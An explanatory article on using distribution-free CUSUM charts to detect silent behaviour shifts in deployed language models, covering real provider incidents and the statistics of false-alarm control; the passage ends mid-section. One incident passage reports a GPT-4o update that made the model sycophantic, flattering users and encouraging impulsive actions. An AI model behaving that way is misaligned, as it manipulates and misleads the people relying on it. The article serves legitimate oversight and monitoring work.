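# Distribution-free CUSUM monitoring of deployed AI models: what it can and cannot guarantee

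## What is a silent behaviour shift, and how could one be noticed?

Distribution-free CUSUM monitoring is a statistical method for detecting a lasting shift in the average of a stream of numbers. CUSUM is short for cumulative sum. The chart adds up small departures from a baseline and raises an alarm when the total grows too large. "Distribution-free" means that, at least over long runs, the rate of false alarms does not depend on the shape of the distribution behind the numbers. CUSUM charts are part of statistical process control, a set of methods factories use to tell ordinary variation from a machine out of adjustment. Statisticians have recently proposed using these methods on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

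Most people use such a model over the internet, through an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The provider runs the model, and users know it by a name, such as GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. The name can stay the same while the behaviour changes. A silent behaviour shift is a lasting change in a deployed AI system's behaviour that nobody announced to the people who rely on it. Sometimes even the provider does not know about it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists who could be harmed: developers whose applications may break, researchers who cannot reproduce their experiments, and regulators who assess a model once and assume that the API still serves it.

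### How a model changes under the same name

The most direct way to change a model's behaviour is to give it new weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that largely fix how it responds. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year. One name can also cover two models at once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), "GPT-5.6 Sol" has meant an August version in ChatGPT and a July version in the company's coding tool, Codex, since 6 August 2026. OpenAI announced that change, so it was not silent, but the same document gives an idea of how far behaviour can move between updates. On deliberately hard prompts about self-harm, an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, stayed within policy 84.4% of the time at first, 87.5% after a May update and 93.7% after a June one. On hateful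 content, the score fell from 100% to 96.5% in June.

A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. A provider may move the model to different hardware, or store its weights at lower numerical precision to save money. It may also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the X platform got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. A system that looks up documents before answering will change when the document collection does, and a stricter safety filter turns some answers into refusals.

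It is hard to know from outside how often silent changes happen. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (each an address at which one provider serves one model) every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at the provider Fireworks, or 2.2 per endpoint per year, and eleven across 71 endpoints at Chutes, or 0.8 per endpoint per year. Their test responds to any systematic difference in the output, including one caused by a change of graphics chips, so the counts presumably include changes that no user would have minded.

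### Three incidents, and who noticed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out new GPT-4o weights that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI attributed this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The pre-launch evaluations and a trial on a small number of users had generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but none of the evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch. It did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear from early usage and user feedback. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about a day.

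A slower case, involving no new weights, came that summer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the company's serving infrastructure. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August, and one occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix on its own platforms by 16 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

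Users had started complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from ordinary feedback, and opened an investigation only towards the end of the month. The company admitted to relying too heavily on noisy evaluations, which had not captured the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that users sent to the wrong server tended to stay there, so some were badly affected while others noticed nothing.

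In spring 2026 much the same thing happened one layer further out, in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes:

| What changed | In effect |
|---|---|
| The default reasoning effort dropped from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April |
| A bug erased the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, once a session had sat idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April |
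| A new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April |

The first change was not strictly silent, because Anthropic had explained it in a dialog inside the product, but the bug was. The length limit had passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop in two models' scores only after the complaints, on one evaluation in a broader set. Here too users noticed first, and Anthropic initially could not reproduce what they described, either by using the product itself or by running its evaluations.

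### When the users change instead

Complaints can increase without any such fault. Usage drift is a change in who uses a system or what they ask of it while the model stays the same, and in practice it occurs alongside real faults. In October 2025, OpenAI's Codex team spent a week investigating reports that its coding agent had got worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that the team found no single large fault that explained them, but did find small ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

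But people had also begun to use Codex differently. A growing share of sessions involved compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has nearly filled its context window and continues from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that results got worse as a session went through more compactions. Users were also connecting more external tools. The average quality of a Codex session could therefore have fallen even if the model had not changed, and a chart of that average would not have shown whether the decline came from the model or from how people used it.

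### From answers to a score stream

Statistical monitoring requires turning a model's behaviour into a score stream, a sequence of numbers such as daily pass rates, refusal rates or answer lengths. The numbers can come from a probe set or from live traffic.

A probe set is a fixed set of prompts sent to the system repeatedly so that its answers can be compared over time. Because the prompts never change, usage drift cannot move the score. Designs differ mostly in which prompts they use. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes one set of prompts for every model and provider. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead searches each endpoint for prompts where two or more next words are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model can change the answer. Chauvin and colleagues send only the letter "x" and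 record the probabilities that the model assigns to the first word or word fragment of its reply. They estimate that doing this hourly at GPT-4.1 prices would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a test built on 100 algebra questions. The cheaper probe is more sensitive, but an alarm from it shows only that something has changed. Finding out whether the model has got worse at algebra still requires an algebra test.

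Sampling live traffic means scoring a portion of the real conversations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a quirk that no ordinary probe set would have been designed to detect. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and when OpenAI counted verbal tics, it found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since that model's launch. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Such counts need no grader, and *You've Changed* similarly compares the distributions of simple linguistic features between two samples of a model's text. The drawbacks of live traffic are that usage drift affects every score and that privacy rules may prevent engineers from seeing the conversations, as they did during Anthropic's 2025 investigation.

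A probe set can detect only changes that affect the system it tests, under the conditions it tests. The Claude Code changes of 2026 did not affect Anthropic's API, so test prompts sent through the API would have missed them. Even in Claude Code, short single questions would have missed the bug that was triggered only after an hour of inactivity.

As a running example, suppose a company that depends on a hosted model sends it the same 200 prompts every day. A second language model, the judge, marks each answer pass or fail. Normally 80% pass. Then the provider changes something, and the underlying pass rate falls to 77% and stays there. The company will accept one false alarm per 550 daily runs, or about one every eighteen months.

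A three-point drop is a realistic size for a shift that people complain about, but it is small enough to be hard to detect. If each answer has an independent 80% chance of passing, the number of passes on a normal day averages 160, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 5.7. It would vary less if some prompts nearly always passed and others nearly always failed. The shift lowers the average by six passes a day, barely more than one standard deviation. Anthropic's routing error would have been even harder to detect in its first weeks, because at 0.8% of requests it would have affected one or two of the 200 prompts. Even at the 16% peak, the pass rate on misrouted prompts would have had to fall from 80% to about 61% to lower the overall rate to 77%.

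### Why not test afresh every day?

The obvious procedure is to run a significance test each morning. At the 5% level, the company would raise an alarm on any day with 150 passes or fewer, because an unchanged model scores that low on about one day in twenty.

A daily test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on average one day in twenty when nothing has changed. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 51% after two weeks and 79% after thirty days. Over 550 days the company should expect 27 or 28 false alarms, when it wanted one. Hourly tests at the same level on 189 endpoints would produce about 227 false alarms a day, and staff who get that many will stop reading them.

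A stricter test reduces false alarms but slows detection. To limit false alarms to one per 550 days, the company would have to raise an alarm only on days with 142 passes or fewer. A model whose pass rate has fallen to 77% produces such a day only about 3% of the time, so detecting the drop would take roughly a month on average.

The daily test ignores the results from earlier days. Ten days at 77% amount to 2,000 graded answers, which shrinks the standard deviation of the pass rate from 2.8 points to 0.9 and makes a three-point fall easy to detect. But nobody knows in advance which ten days to pool, and trying every possible window brings back the problem of repeated testing. Sequential methods, of which the CUSUM is among the oldest, are designed for this situation. They accumulate evidence from day to day and set a threshold that accounts for the repeated tests.

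### Xie's proposal

Yao Xie of the Georgia Institute of Technology argues that language models need this treatment. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), written in June for a discussion in *The American Statistician*, she treats the deployment of a language model as a problem of statistical process control. She shifts the question about a deployed system from whether an answer is good to "Has the system's behavior changed?"

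She represents each completed interaction as a triple: the prompt with its context, the model's response, and any feedback that follows from a user or a tool. Successive triples depend on one another because people adapt their next prompt to the last answer. A scoring rule reduces each interaction to one number, Zₜ, which might measure calibration, safety or agreement with later corrections. She prefers to base the scores on the observable record because a deployed model's internal workings are often inaccessible.

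Her second concern is whether a statistical guarantee still holds under the conditions of use, which she calls validity. Conformal prediction is a popular way to attach guaranteed error rates to a model's outputs. In its classical form, it assumes that the order of the data does not matter. Deployment breaks that assumption when users adapt or the provider updates the model.

Monitoring comes last, and here the proposal takes a compact form. The alarm time is

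τ = the first t at which Wₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b,

where Wₜ is some statistic computed from all the scores so far and b is a threshold chosen to control false alarms while the system still behaves as it did in a reference period. An alarm might trigger recalibration, human review or the suspension of a feature. It might also mean that guarantees worked out before the change no longer apply and somebody has to rebuild them.

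Xie reports no experiment and does not commit to a particular Wₜ or a rule for b. One candidate comes from her work on manufacturing. *Distribution-Free Online Change Detection for Low-Rank Images* (Gong, Kim and Xie, 2024) develops a CUSUM for images such as those of successive layers in 3D printing. Consecutive images resemble each other, neighbouring pixels vary together, and the values need not follow a bell curve. Scores from a language model are likely to have similar properties, because one bad server can distort results for several days in a row, similar prompts tend to fail together, and pass rates and answer lengths need not follow a bell curve.

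The two settings differ in where the baseline comes from. Every printed circuit board can be compared with a design that was fixed before production started. A language model has no such design, so the company in the example knows its 80% only from the days on which it assumed nothing was wrong.

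## How does a CUSUM work, and what does an average run length promise?

Suppose for now that the company's baseline of 80% is right. The company needs a rule that adds up small shortfalls but not ordinary noise. E. S. Page published such a rule in 1954 for industrial quality control. According to TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection*, the control charts of the time flagged individual extreme measurements and were poor at detecting small, persistent shifts.

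For a score that might fall, Page's chart tracks a single number S, which starts at zero. After each new score, the company computes

S = max(0, previous S + baseline − score − K)

and raises an alarm if S ≥ H. K is the allowance, a fixed amount subtracted at every step, and H is the control limit. In Xie's notation, S would be the statistic Wₜ and H the threshold b.

Take a baseline of 80, K = 1 and H = 6, all in percentage points, and six days of scores:

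| Day | Score | Baseline − score − K | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 81 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 78 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 77 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 78 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 76 | 3 | 7 |

The alarm comes on day 6. The daily test at the 5% level would not have raised an alarm on any of these days, because it does so only at 150 or fewer passes, and the worst score, 76%, is 152 passes. These values of K and H are convenient only for hand arithmetic. The company's pass rate has a day-to-day standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so with H = 6 an unchanged model would set off an alarm roughly every four weeks.

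### The reset, the second sum and the allowance

On day 2 the sum would have dropped to −2, so the rule reset it to zero. Without this reset, good days would push the sum below zero, and later bad days would first have to bring it back up. With K = 1, an unchanged model lowers a plain running sum by one point a day on average, so the sum would be near −100 after 100 normal days. If the model then fell to 77%, the sum would rise by two points a day and take about 50 days to return to zero.

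The reset also means that the company doesn't have to choose which days to pool. S always equals the largest total over any run of days ending today, or zero if every such total is negative. On day 6, S is 7, which is the total since day 3. The totals since day 1 and day 4 are smaller, at 5 and 6. Comparing S with a single limit therefore in effect checks every starting day at once. The last day on which S was zero also gives a rough date for the change. Here that is day 2, which suggests that the decline began on day 3.

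This chart cannot detect a rise. A move in either direction may matter for a refusal rate or an answer length, so the company would run a second sum that adds score − baseline − K, and raise an alarm when either sum reaches H. If both sums use the same K and H and the scores vary symmetrically, false alarms become about twice as frequent, and the company would need a higher H to keep them to one per 550 runs.

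The usual allowance is half the shift the company most wants to catch. Chatterjee and Qiu (2009), in *Distribution-Free Cumulative Sum Control Charts Using Bootstrap-Based Control Limits*, describe this choice as optimal under certain regularity conditions. For a three-point drop, it gives K = 1.5, or 0.53 standard deviations. Each day then moves the sum down by 1.5 points on average before the drop and up by 1.5 points on average after it. After a one-point drop, each day would still move the sum down by 0.5 points on average, so it would keep falling back to zero, and an alarm would require a chance run of bad days. A smaller K would help detect such slight shifts, but it lets more noise accumulate, and the higher H needed to compensate delays detection of larger shifts.

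### Average run length and detection delay

The run length is the number of observations from the start of monitoring to the first alarm. Its expected value when no change ever happens is the in-control average run length, ARL0 = E∞[T], where T is the time of the first alarm and the subscript ∞ means that no change ever happens. The detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. Kenett and Pollak observe in *On assessing the performance of sequential procedures for detecting a change* that researchers in process control have judged charts mostly by ARL0 and the average detection delay.

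ARL0 is a waiting time. With an ARL0 of 10,000, an unchanged system produces about one false alarm per 10,000 observations in the long run, provided that the chart restarts after each alarm. TU Berlin warns against reading ARL0 as a probability. An ARL0 of 10,000 does not mean that any particular decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong.

An ARL0 is measured in observations, so the calendar time it represents depends on how often the company runs its prompts. With hourly instead of daily runs, an ARL0 of 550 would represent about 23 days, and the company would need an ARL0 of about 13,200 to keep the eighteen-month average. False alarms also add up across charts. If each of the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored hourly had its own chart with an ARL0 of 550, the staff would face about eight false alarms a day in total.

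In 1971, Lorden formalized the question of which procedure has the shortest delay among all those with the same ARL0. He measured delay by its worst case, the largest expected delay over every possible time of change and every possible sequence of scores before it. He proved that the CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the smallest possible value as ARL0 grows without limit. In 1986, Moustakides proved that the CUSUM attains the smallest value exactly for every finite ARL0.

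Both theorems assume independent observations with a known density f₀ before the change and a known density f₁ after it. The optimal chart adds log(f₁(y)/f₀(y)) for each score y, a quantity that is positive when the score is more likely under the changed system than under the unchanged one. If both densities are normal with standard deviation σ, and the mean falls by δ, this works out as

(δ/σ²) × (baseline − y − δ/2),

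which is Page's increment with K = δ/2, multiplied by a constant. That is where the rule of halving the shift comes from.

The company meets neither condition, because it does not know in advance how far a future update will move the pass rate, and its scores may be correlated from day to day. When the size of the shift is unknown, TU Berlin recommends a variant that uses the best-fitting shift from a range of candidates, which needs more memory. Page's version is still a sensible chart when the theorem's conditions don't hold, but the theorem then no longer guarantees that no other chart is faster.

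The same theory explains why a CUSUM can make false alarms much rarer with little extra delay. When H is large, ARL0 grows exponentially with H, while the delay grows only linearly. In the running example σ² is 8, so the constant δ/σ² is 3/8 per percentage point. If the scores are independent and close to normal, raising H by about 1.85 points doubles ARL0. After a three-point drop the sum climbs by 1.5 points a day, so the higher threshold adds only about 1.25 days to the delay.

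### When the false alarms come

An ARL0 of 550 days does not mean that the first false alarm arrives around day 550. While nothing has changed, the sum keeps returning to zero, and every return starts a fresh attempt at reaching H, with the same small chance of success. The number of attempts before one succeeds follows a geometric distribution, like the number of throws of a die before the first six. The waiting time is therefore roughly exponential:

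P(false alarm by time t) ≈ 1 − e^(−t/ARL0).

For the company this gives:

| Days since the start | As a fraction of ARL0 | Chance of a false alarm by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 55 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 381 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 550 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,650 | 3 | 95% |

Half of such monitors give a false alarm within about 381 days, and one in twenty runs for more than four and a half years without one. Because the waiting time is exponential, a monitor that has run for a year without a false alarm has the same chance of giving one the next day as a new monitor.

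In *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, Pollak and Tartakovsky prove a general theorem of this kind for independent observations and test the approximation with 100,000 simulated runs at each threshold. In an exponential distribution, the standard deviation equals the mean. In their CUSUM runs, the standard deviation was 120 when the mean was 121 observations, and 396.8 when the mean was 397.2. They judged the fit very good once the ARL0 reached about 120, well below the company's 550.

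The formula also gives the share of a group of monitors that should raise a false alarm within a given time. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applied a change detector to heart attack patients. With an ARL0 of about 180 measurements, 1 − e^(−60/180), or 28%, of monitors should give a false alarm within 60 measurements if nothing changes. Among patients who survived, 39% had an alarm in that time. At a stricter threshold, with an ARL0 of about 1,203, the formula predicted 5% and the study found 23%. The study concluded that potassium levels shift in survivors too, though by less than in those who die. That may well be right, but a wrong model of ordinary variation could also produce the extra alarms, and the number of alarms alone can't show which explanation is correct.

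### A cap on ever raising a false alarm

Some users will dislike a guarantee under which a false alarm is certain to come eventually. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, sets out three possible requirements:

- ARL0 is at least some number γ.
- The chance of a false alarm within a fixed horizon of m observations is at most α.
- The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, however long monitoring continues.

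A monitor cannot have both a finite ARL0 and a cap below 100% on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) explain why in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*. If the cap is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that an unchanged system never sets off an alarm, which makes the average time to a false alarm infinite. Conversely, if that average is finite, a false alarm will eventually occur.

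The lifetime cap slows detection. One way to meet it, which Song describes, is to start a new test at each time and give each test a share of the 5%. Because the shares can total no more than 5% over an unlimited future, later tests get tiny shares and need very strong evidence to raise an alarm. Yang, Eckley and Fearnhead (2024) similarly note, in *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks*, that the threshold has to rise over time. With Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's methods, the delay grows with the logarithm of ARL0 under an ARL0 guarantee, but with the logarithm of the time before the change under a lifetime cap. Under the cap, a change therefore takes longer to detect if the model has behaved well for longer.

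Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend the cap where a false alarm would be unacceptable, and ARL0 where an occasional one is tolerable. If the company's alarm only sends an engineer to look at some answers, wasting one morning every eighteen months does little harm, and ARL0 is the natural choice. If the alarm automatically withdrew a medical product or voided a contract, a cap would make more sense.

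A limit on the chance of a false alarm over a fixed period often suits a contract or a trial better than either. Yang and colleagues use this kind of limit because capping the error over an unlimited future tends to make a procedure too cautious in practice. Suppose the company signs up for 90 days. With an ARL0 of 550, the exponential formula gives a 15% chance of a false alarm in that time. Reducing that chance to 5% would require an ARL0 of about 1,750.

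### The dispute over ARL0

ARL0 is an average, so detectors with very different patterns of false alarms can have the same ARL0. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, calls it "only a mean constraint" and gives the example of a detector that ignores the data and tosses a coin to decide whether to raise its alarm at time 1 or time 7. Its ARL0 is 4, but half of its false alarms come at the first observation. Similarly, a detector that raised its alarm on day 1 or day 1,099 with equal probability would exactly meet the company's target of 550 days.

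Practical charts can also concentrate their false-alarm risk at the start. Ramdas constructs one with an ARL0 of 100 that gives a false alarm on the first observation 10% of the time and on each later one about 0.9% of the time. If the mean has already shifted by one standard deviation when monitoring starts, this chart detects the shift on the first observation with probability 39%, compared with 9% for a steady chart with the same ARL0. Its worst-case delay is slightly longer, at 11.5 observations against 10.8. Practitioners have used such head starts in CUSUM charts since the 1980s, and they could be useful just after an announced update. But someone who knew only the ARL0 would not expect a 10% chance of a false alarm on the first observation. Ramdas also studies a stronger requirement, under which the chance of a false alarm by time t never exceeds t/ARL0. E-detectors, which build their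 evidence from bets against "no change", satisfy this requirement automatically.

Yajun Mei raised a different objection in a 2008 paper, asking whether ARL0 is always an informative criterion. *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* describes Mei's examples as cases in which ARL0 is infinite although the detection delay is finite. They involve a system with several possible baselines, and ARL0 is averaged over all of them. An infinite ARL0 meets any target, so setting a target doesn't help in choosing a threshold.

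A milder version can happen to the company. Suppose it sets K = 1.5 and chooses H to give an ARL0 of 550 at a true pass rate of 80%, but the unchanged model's true rate is equally likely to be 79% or 81%. A standard approximation for independent, normal scores puts the average time to a false alarm at about 62 days at 79% and 9,400 days at 81%. The overall ARL0 is then about 4,700 days, or nearly thirteen years, even though half of such companies would wait only two months on average. Mei proposed other measures, including an expected false alarm rate. Averaging the two false alarm rates instead of the two waiting times gives about one false alarm per 120 days, which is a much better warning of what the company may face.

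Dependence between scores causes similar problems. Scores that share an unknown baseline are dependent because each one carries information about the level of the next. Temporary drops in the pass rate also create dependence. If a slow server occasionally lowers the pass rate for a week, and the company counts this as normal, false alarms will come in clusters. A chart restarted during a bad week may soon give a second alarm, but ARL0 measures only the average wait for the first.

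Several statisticians sided with Mei. *Discussion on "Is average run length to false alarm always an informative criterion?"* (2008) argued that detection is local and that limits on false alarms should be local too. Chan and Lai treated the unknown baseline in a Bayesian way and argued that complex systems need better measures than ARL0. *Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013) sets the threshold to limit the probability of a false alarm in any window of a given length, which is usually more demanding than a limit on ARL0. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) credits Lai with proving in 1998 that limiting the false-alarm probability in the worst window, if its length is well chosen, is a stronger condition than limiting ARL0.

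The defence of ARL0 rests on the exponential distribution. Pollak and Tartakovsky argued in 2007 that ARL0 is "an exhaustive performance metric", and *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the First Exit Time of the Shiryaev-Roberts Diffusion* (2017) restates their reasoning. An exponential distribution is fully determined by its mean, so if false-alarm times are close to exponential, ARL0 fixes the risk in every window. The chance of a false alarm in the next m observations, given none so far, is about 1 − (1 − 1/ARL0)ᵐ, which is 5.3% for 30 daily observations and an ARL0 of 550. A local limit on that chance would then be equivalent to a requirement on ARL0.

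This is a good reply to the worry about early false alarms, as long as the chart is an ordinary CUSUM that starts at zero and the scores are independent with a known baseline. It does not apply to Mei's examples, which do not assume a known baseline. The company has reason to doubt both the baseline and the independence, so besides ARL0 it should ask for the share of simulated runs without any change that end in an alarm within 30 days. If that share is far above 5%, a few very long runs are pulling the average up to 550 despite the early false alarms.

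## How can the alarm threshold be set without knowing how the scores are distributed?

The company still needs a value of H that gives an ARL0 of 550 days. If its daily scores were independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation with K = 1.5 points (0.53σ) would give an H of 4.3σ, or about 12 points. Normality is a reasonable assumption for a pass rate over 200 prompts, but many other scores are far from normal. Answer lengths have a long right tail because a few answers are many times longer than usual, and the rate of a rare failure is zero on most days.

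The shape of the distribution can greatly affect the ARL0. Suppose the company watches for a rise in a score that follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. If it keeps K at 0.53σ and H at 4.3σ, its ARL0 will be about 125 days instead of 550, because one or two unusually large values can carry the sum most of the way to the limit. Chatterjee and Qiu warn that the error can go in either direction. If the ARL0 is far above the target, the limit is too high and the chart is slow to react to a real change.

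Distribution-free charts are meant to let the threshold be set without knowing how the scores are distributed, but statisticians use the term for two different guarantees. Charts based on signs or ranks can have exactly the same false-alarm behaviour for every continuous distribution if the scores are independent. Other charts use the raw scores and allow for correlation over time, but their false-alarm rate is only approximately right. The approximation improves as the chart accumulates more scores before an alarm.

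### Exact guarantees from signs and ranks

Suppose the company knows the median of its score. Each day it records +1 if the score is below the median and −1 if it is above. While nothing changes, these signs behave like tosses of a fair coin, whether the scores are normal, skewed or heavy-tailed. The company can therefore run a CUSUM on the signs and calculate its ARL0 as it would for coin tosses. Ranks work similarly, because if independent scores all come from one continuous distribution, every ordering of them is equally likely. A chart that uses only the ordering therefore behaves the same whatever that distribution is.

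Under the strict definition that Mukherjee, Graham and Chakraborti give in *Distribution-Free Exceedance CUSUM Control Charts for Location*, a chart is distribution-free if its run length, while nothing has changed, has the same distribution for every continuous distribution of the scores. Their own chart does not require a known median. It takes the median of a reference sample, counts how many of each new batch of n scores exceed it, and adds that count minus n/2 to a CUSUM. The sample median will differ slightly from the true median, so the probability that a new score exceeds it is not exactly one half, and nobody knows how far off it is. The guarantee is therefore exact only as an average over all the reference samples that the company might have drawn.

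Because the shape of the score distribution has no effect, a threshold found for one distribution works for all. *Nonparametric Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Detecting Arbitrary Distributional Changes* (2017) describes how to find it by simulating scores from any convenient continuous distribution, such as the normal, and adjusting the threshold by bisection until the average run length before a false alarm (ARL0) matches the target. The paper tabulates thresholds from 10,000 simulated runs for ARL0 values between 200 and 1,000.

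Signs and ranks don't measure how far a score has moved. A sign chart treats a day with a 40% pass rate the same as a day with 79% if both are below the reference value. This limits the effect of extreme values and can help when the scores have heavy tails. Mukherjee and colleagues found that their chart, which uses less information than a full ranking, outperformed a rank-based CUSUM for most of the heavy-tailed distributions they tested.

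Pass rates also violate the requirement that scores have a continuous distribution. A score based on 200 prompts can take only 201 values, and on about 7% of normal days it would equal the median of 160 passes, so it would count as neither above nor below. Breaking ties at random restores the guarantee for ranks but adds some noise. Dependence between days is harder to correct. If bad days tend to follow bad days, the signs come in runs, and the calculation for a fair coin no longer applies.

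### Resampling the reference period

Another approach uses the reference scores in place of the unknown distribution. The company draws from them at random with replacement (the bootstrap) to create thousands of artificial histories in which nothing changes. It runs the CUSUM on each and adjusts H until the average run length reaches 550. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) calibrates a single control limit this way.

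Chatterjee and Qiu use a sequence of limits that depend on the "sprint length", the number of observations since the sum was last zero. A sum that recently left zero has had little time to grow through ordinary noise, so a fairly small value is more suspicious then than after a long sprint. For each sprint length, they simulate many sums and take a high percentile as a provisional limit. They draw the simulated scores from a smoothed version of the reference data, so the scores can also fall between observed values. They then scale all the limits together until the simulated ARL0 matches the target. Beyond some maximum sprint length they use one constant limit, and their results were fairly stable when that maximum was between 20 and 50.

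The bootstrap adapts to skewed and lumpy distributions while still using the size of each score. However, when it draws days one at a time, it assumes they are independent. This scatters the days of a bad week across the artificial history, so the threshold suits scores that have the same distribution as the real ones but don't depend on earlier days. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* treats correlated data separately for this reason.

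### Why one score resembles the next

Many AI scores are correlated with earlier ones. For example, an outage or a faulty server that affects several runs lowers their scores together, as Anthropic's sticky routing could have done in 2025.

In live traffic, successive scores can also be dependent because they often come from a single user session. For example, a user who asks about badly documented software may get five poor answers in a row.

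Caching can create dependence even in a probe set. Suppose software between the company and the model stores each answer and reuses it for a week. The company then grades the same 200 answers seven times and, if the judge is consistent, gets the same pass rate each time.

The company may also cause the dependence by plotting a seven-day moving average. Each point then shares six of its seven days with the next, so consecutive points have a correlation of 6/7, or about 0.86, even when the daily scores are independent.

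Some of this dependence is avoidable. The company can switch off the cache, monitor daily scores instead of moving averages, and score only one answer per session. For what remains, it needs a measure of how much the dependence slows the averaging out of noise. The average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. For correlated scores, the variance of the average is approximately Ω²/n when n is large, where

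Ω² = σ² + 2 × (covariance at lag 1 + covariance at lag 2 + …).

This is the variance parameter. For independent scores, all the covariances are zero, so Ω² = σ². For the cached pass rates, Ω² = 7σ², because seven copies of a score carry no more information than one. If high scores tended to alternate with low ones, the covariances would be negative and Ω² would be smaller than σ².

A histogram of the scores is not enough to determine Ω², which also depends on the order of the scores. Two streams with identical histograms can differ sevenfold in Ω².

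### The CUSUM as a reflected Brownian motion

In 2007, Kim, Alexopoulos, Tsui and Wilson published a way to calculate the limit H for Page's CUSUM from σ and Ω² alone, without a model of the scores or trial-and-error simulation. Their chart uses K = kσ.

The calculation starts from an extension of the central limit theorem. The ordinary theorem implies that if nothing changes, the total deviation of n scores from the baseline is approximately normal, with variance nΩ². The functional central limit theorem covers the whole path by which the total got there. Write Y₁, Y₂, … for the scores and μ for the baseline, and consider

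(1/(Ω√n)) × the sum of (Yᵢ − μ) over the first nt scores, for t between 0 and 1.

As n grows, this path behaves more and more like standard Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose movements over separate intervals are independent and normal, with variance equal to the interval's length. Liu (2022), in *Distribution-Free Statistical Process Control and Bayesian Feasibility Determination*, makes this theorem the central assumption of a related chart. The method is distribution-free because, in the limit, the distribution of the individual scores and their correlations matter only through μ and Ω².

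The CUSUM also subtracts K at every step, so without the reset its total would behave, over long stretches, like a Brownian motion with a downward drift of K per day and a variance of Ω² per day. With the reset, S always equals the total without the reset minus the lowest value of that total so far, including its starting value of zero. Applying this rule to a Brownian motion produces a reflected Brownian motion, a path that drifts down towards zero and is pushed back up each time it gets there.

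ARL0 is then approximately the average time that this reflected path takes to climb from zero to H. Let m(s) be the expected remaining time when the sum stands at s. During a short interval dt, the sum moves by −K dt on average, with variance Ω² dt, and the expected remaining time must fall by exactly dt on average. That gives the equation

½Ω² m″(s) − K m′(s) = −1,

with m(H) = 0, because the wait ends at H, and m′(0) = 0, which is the mathematical form of the reflection. The solution has slope

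m′(s) = (1 − exp(2Ks/Ω²))/K,

and integrating from 0 to H yields the average time from a fresh start:

m(0) = (Ω²/2K²) [exp(2KH/Ω²) − 1 − 2KH/Ω²].

One correction remains. A Brownian path is continuous and touches H exactly, but a real CUSUM moves in daily jumps. When it crosses H, it lands somewhat above. When it falls to zero, it would usually have landed somewhat below if the reset had not stopped it. For independent normal scores and a small allowance, each of these overshoots averages about 0.583σ. The discrete sum therefore behaves like a Brownian motion that has to climb 2 × 0.583σ, or 1.166σ, further than H. David Siegmund had derived this correction for normal scores, and the 2007 chart carries it over to correlated ones by replacing σ with Ω:

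ARL0 ≈ (Ω²/2K²) [exp(x) − 1 − x], where x = 2K(H + 1.166Ω)/Ω².

This version applies to a chart that monitors movement in one direction. For a chart with two sums, *New Control Charts for Monitoring Univariate Autocorrelated Processes and High-Dimensional Profiles* (Lee, 2011) sets the right-hand side to twice the desired ARL0, because each sum can produce only half of the false alarms. The equation can't be solved for H algebraically, but a computer can find H almost instantly by trying values and narrowing the range.

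### Why the allowance should be small

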